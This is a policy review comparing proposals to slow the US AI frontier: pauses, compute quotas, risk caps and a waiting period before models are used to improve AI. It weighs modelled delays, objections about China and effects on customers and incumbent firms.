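The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, published in August 2026, sets out four options for the US government, roughly in order of difficulty:

| Option | Where it departs from the simple model | What a regulator must observe |
|---|---|---|
| A temporary pause on improving frontier models | Waiting makes the next step safer | That no computing power trains or improves models |
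| At least 70% of computing power for customers and 25% for published safety research | Safety research raises the danger level | How each company uses its chips, and what it publishes |
| Only models at least nine months old may help with AI research | AI speeds up its own progress | Which models do the research |
| A cap on each company's risk, such as 1% a month | Assessors can see danger before a crossing | The risk itself |

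Under the second option, a regulator would struggle to separate safety research from capability research, because most research is partly both. The AI Futures Project would instead make companies publish the code and results from their safety quota, with a few exceptions. A company that used the quota for capability research would fund the work alone but share the benefit with its competitors.

The first three options all depend heavily on whether safety research works. In Gan's scenario, if the research produces nothing, a version of the second option raises the chance of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points and a version of the third raises it by 16.8, because the world spends longer with dangerous models without gaining any protection.

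The AI Futures Project wants most of the delay to come late, when the risk is higher and more capable AI can help with safety research. But Gan finds that an early pause is usually better, because what people learn then protects every later model. In one version of the scenario, a 12-month pause at the start lowers the risk from 75 to 15 percent. A late pause does well only if better AI makes safety research more productive and early knowledge also becomes outdated. If productivity triples and half of the early knowledge is lost, the best pause starts after about nine months, but it lowers the risk only to 27 percent, compared with 30 percent for an immediate pause.

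In August, the AI Futures Project considered the risk cap the best option in the long run. By November its staff were more doubtful about using it soon. Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, compares such a rule to driving towards a cliff and planning to brake near the edge. Even a driver who knows exactly where the edge is may find that the brakes are weaker than expected. Westover adds that nobody yet knows how to show that a dangerously capable model is safe. Assessors would have to rely on judgment while under heavy pressure to approve, and companies might carry on as before with official approval.

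In a newer proposal, *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) would have each company log every job run on its chips, classify it by whether it improves capability, and publish the totals after an independent auditor has checked them. A cap would then limit capability research to 15 percent of computing power. They roughly estimate that a cap from January 2027 would delay the "intelligence explosion" by a year. The term refers to a period of very fast progress driven by AI systems doing AI research.

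Simple arithmetic suggests why the delay would be about a year. In Larsen and Dean's example company, capability research uses 64 percent of the chips, so the cap cuts it by a factor of 4.3. If the company's computing power quadruples every year, as in Gan's scenario, research returns to its old scale after about 12 and a half months. The cap loosens over time because it limits research to a share of a growing total. Westover suggests limiting research to 10 percent of what companies spent on computing at the end of 2026, which would not loosen in this way. Larsen and Dean accept that a year would probably not be enough to prevent an AI takeover, and want governments to use it to negotiate something more lasting.

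### A wait before AI improves AI

*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, September 2026) calls for slower progress in AI capability so that work on preventing risks can keep up. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) outlines legislation with five elements: risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators with roughly the same access as employees, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and government power over the pace of the frontier.

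Amodei rejects one assumption of the stock model. He thinks the size of the risk depends on how developers build and guard their systems, and is not fixed like the odds in a roll of "grim cosmic dice," as some people imagine. In this report's terms, good work raises the danger level, the capability at which AI becomes dangerous. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) complains that Amodei asserts rather than argues that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job.

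The speed limit would make a company wait perhaps 60 to 90 days after training a much more capable model before using it to improve future models, and a government agency could lengthen the wait. Unlike Koh and Sanguanmoo's speed limit, it restricts what a company does with a model, not how capable the model can be. But it is similarly adaptive if the agency responds to evidence.

A small example shows what a wait can achieve. Suppose a lab needs 12 months to build its next model, and each new model doubles the speed of research once the lab starts using it. With a two-month wait, the lab carries on with the previous model in the meantime:

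| Model | Finished without a wait | Finished with a two-month wait | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Month 12 | Month 12 | None |
| Second | Month 18 | Month 19 | 1 month |
| Third | Month 21 | Month 23 | 2 months |
| Fourth | Month 22.5 | Month 25.5 | 3 months |

The first wait delays the lab by only one month, because the older model still does half as much work as the new one would have done. The delays then add up. If AI didn't speed up research at all, the wait would have no effect, so people who doubt that AI will rapidly improve itself have little reason to oppose the wait.

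More detailed models give similar results. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress to estimate the delay to superintelligence (ASI). *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) estimates that a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay full automation of AI research by about two months, and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. Both analyses use models from the same family, so their agreement isn't independent confirmation, and Lifland stresses that the uncertainty is high.

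Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait for its frontier models as an experiment. If the wait applied throughout the period of rapid progress, Gould and Bostock estimate that the resulting delay would be 37 days, while Lifland estimates two to four weeks. Anthropic is also delaying a pretraining run by six weeks. Lifland expects this to set back dangerous capabilities by only two or three days because the company's other research continues. After reading the second essay, Häggström concluded that the driver in the fog was really slowing from 90 to 85 km/h.

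To enforce the wait, a regulator would have to know which models a lab has finished, which of them count as much more capable, and which ones its researchers are using. Evaluators inside the company could probably find this out. Whether a model counts as much more capable is the easiest of these to dispute, because a lab could release a series of small improvements and claim that none was large enough to trigger the wait.

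### Rivals abroad, costs and incumbents

The most common objection to all these proposals is that if the United States slowed down, China would overtake it. The AI Futures Project puts the American lead at about four to eight months, but estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if American progress stopped, because Chinese companies learn a great deal from American models and methods. An American slowdown would therefore slow China too, and the United States could speed up again if its lead became too small. Better security might lengthen the lead, since at present a rival could steal much of what American labs discover.

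That reply allows for about one extra year. Amodei argued in his first essay that even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. He opposes a general pause, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. He wants the United States to coordinate with China on safety while keeping its export controls. Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years, and that no country can gain that much time by itself. He would pause AI research now while trying to negotiate an international agreement.

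Gan's model suggests that the disagreement is about how productive safety research is. If it is as productive as the scenario assumes, a year of delay can lower the risk from 75 to 2 percent. If it is half as productive, a year is not enough to keep the risk under the promised ceiling. Amodei's optimism therefore requires productive safety research, perhaps with help from AI itself, and Lifland's pessimism about acting alone follows if the research is much less productive. Measuring that productivity well would do more to settle the argument than another estimate of China's lead.

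The proposals would affect customers very differently. Under Gan's strictest policy, they get nothing for two and a half years. In Larsen and Dean's example, moving computing power out of capability research raises the share that serves customers from 19 to 51 percent, so people would get more of today's AI but wait longer for better AI. The think tank IFP would postpone the effects on customers by making pacing conditional. Companies would shift resources away from automated AI research only after it passed a threshold that carefully chosen evidence had linked to severe risk. Westover's point about weak brakes also applies to IFP's proposal, and the AI Futures Project recommends practicing milder rules now so that auditors know how to enforce the stricter ones.

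According to Leicht (2026) in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, the main advantage of pacing over a pause is that it lets people speed up or slow down AI development, whereas after a pause they might resume in a worse position. Leicht also warns that nobody has agreed on what pacing means in practice, so its supporters can promise benefits that no actual rule would deliver.

Some people suspect that pacing rules, like other regulation, protect the leading companies, and Amodei acknowledges that people accuse Anthropic of seeking such protection. How fair the accusation is depends on the rule. A wait that applies only to models at the frontier holds back the leaders and gives followers time to catch up. If a rule caps the share of computing power that companies can use for research, a company with ten times as many chips as its rival can still do ten times as much research, so it keeps its advantage.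 A cap on assessed risk gives officials the most discretion, and the AI Futures Project warns that a government could use it to punish a company it disliked. Rules based on chips and dates are cruder, but a company that suspects unfair treatment can check whether its competitors are following them.
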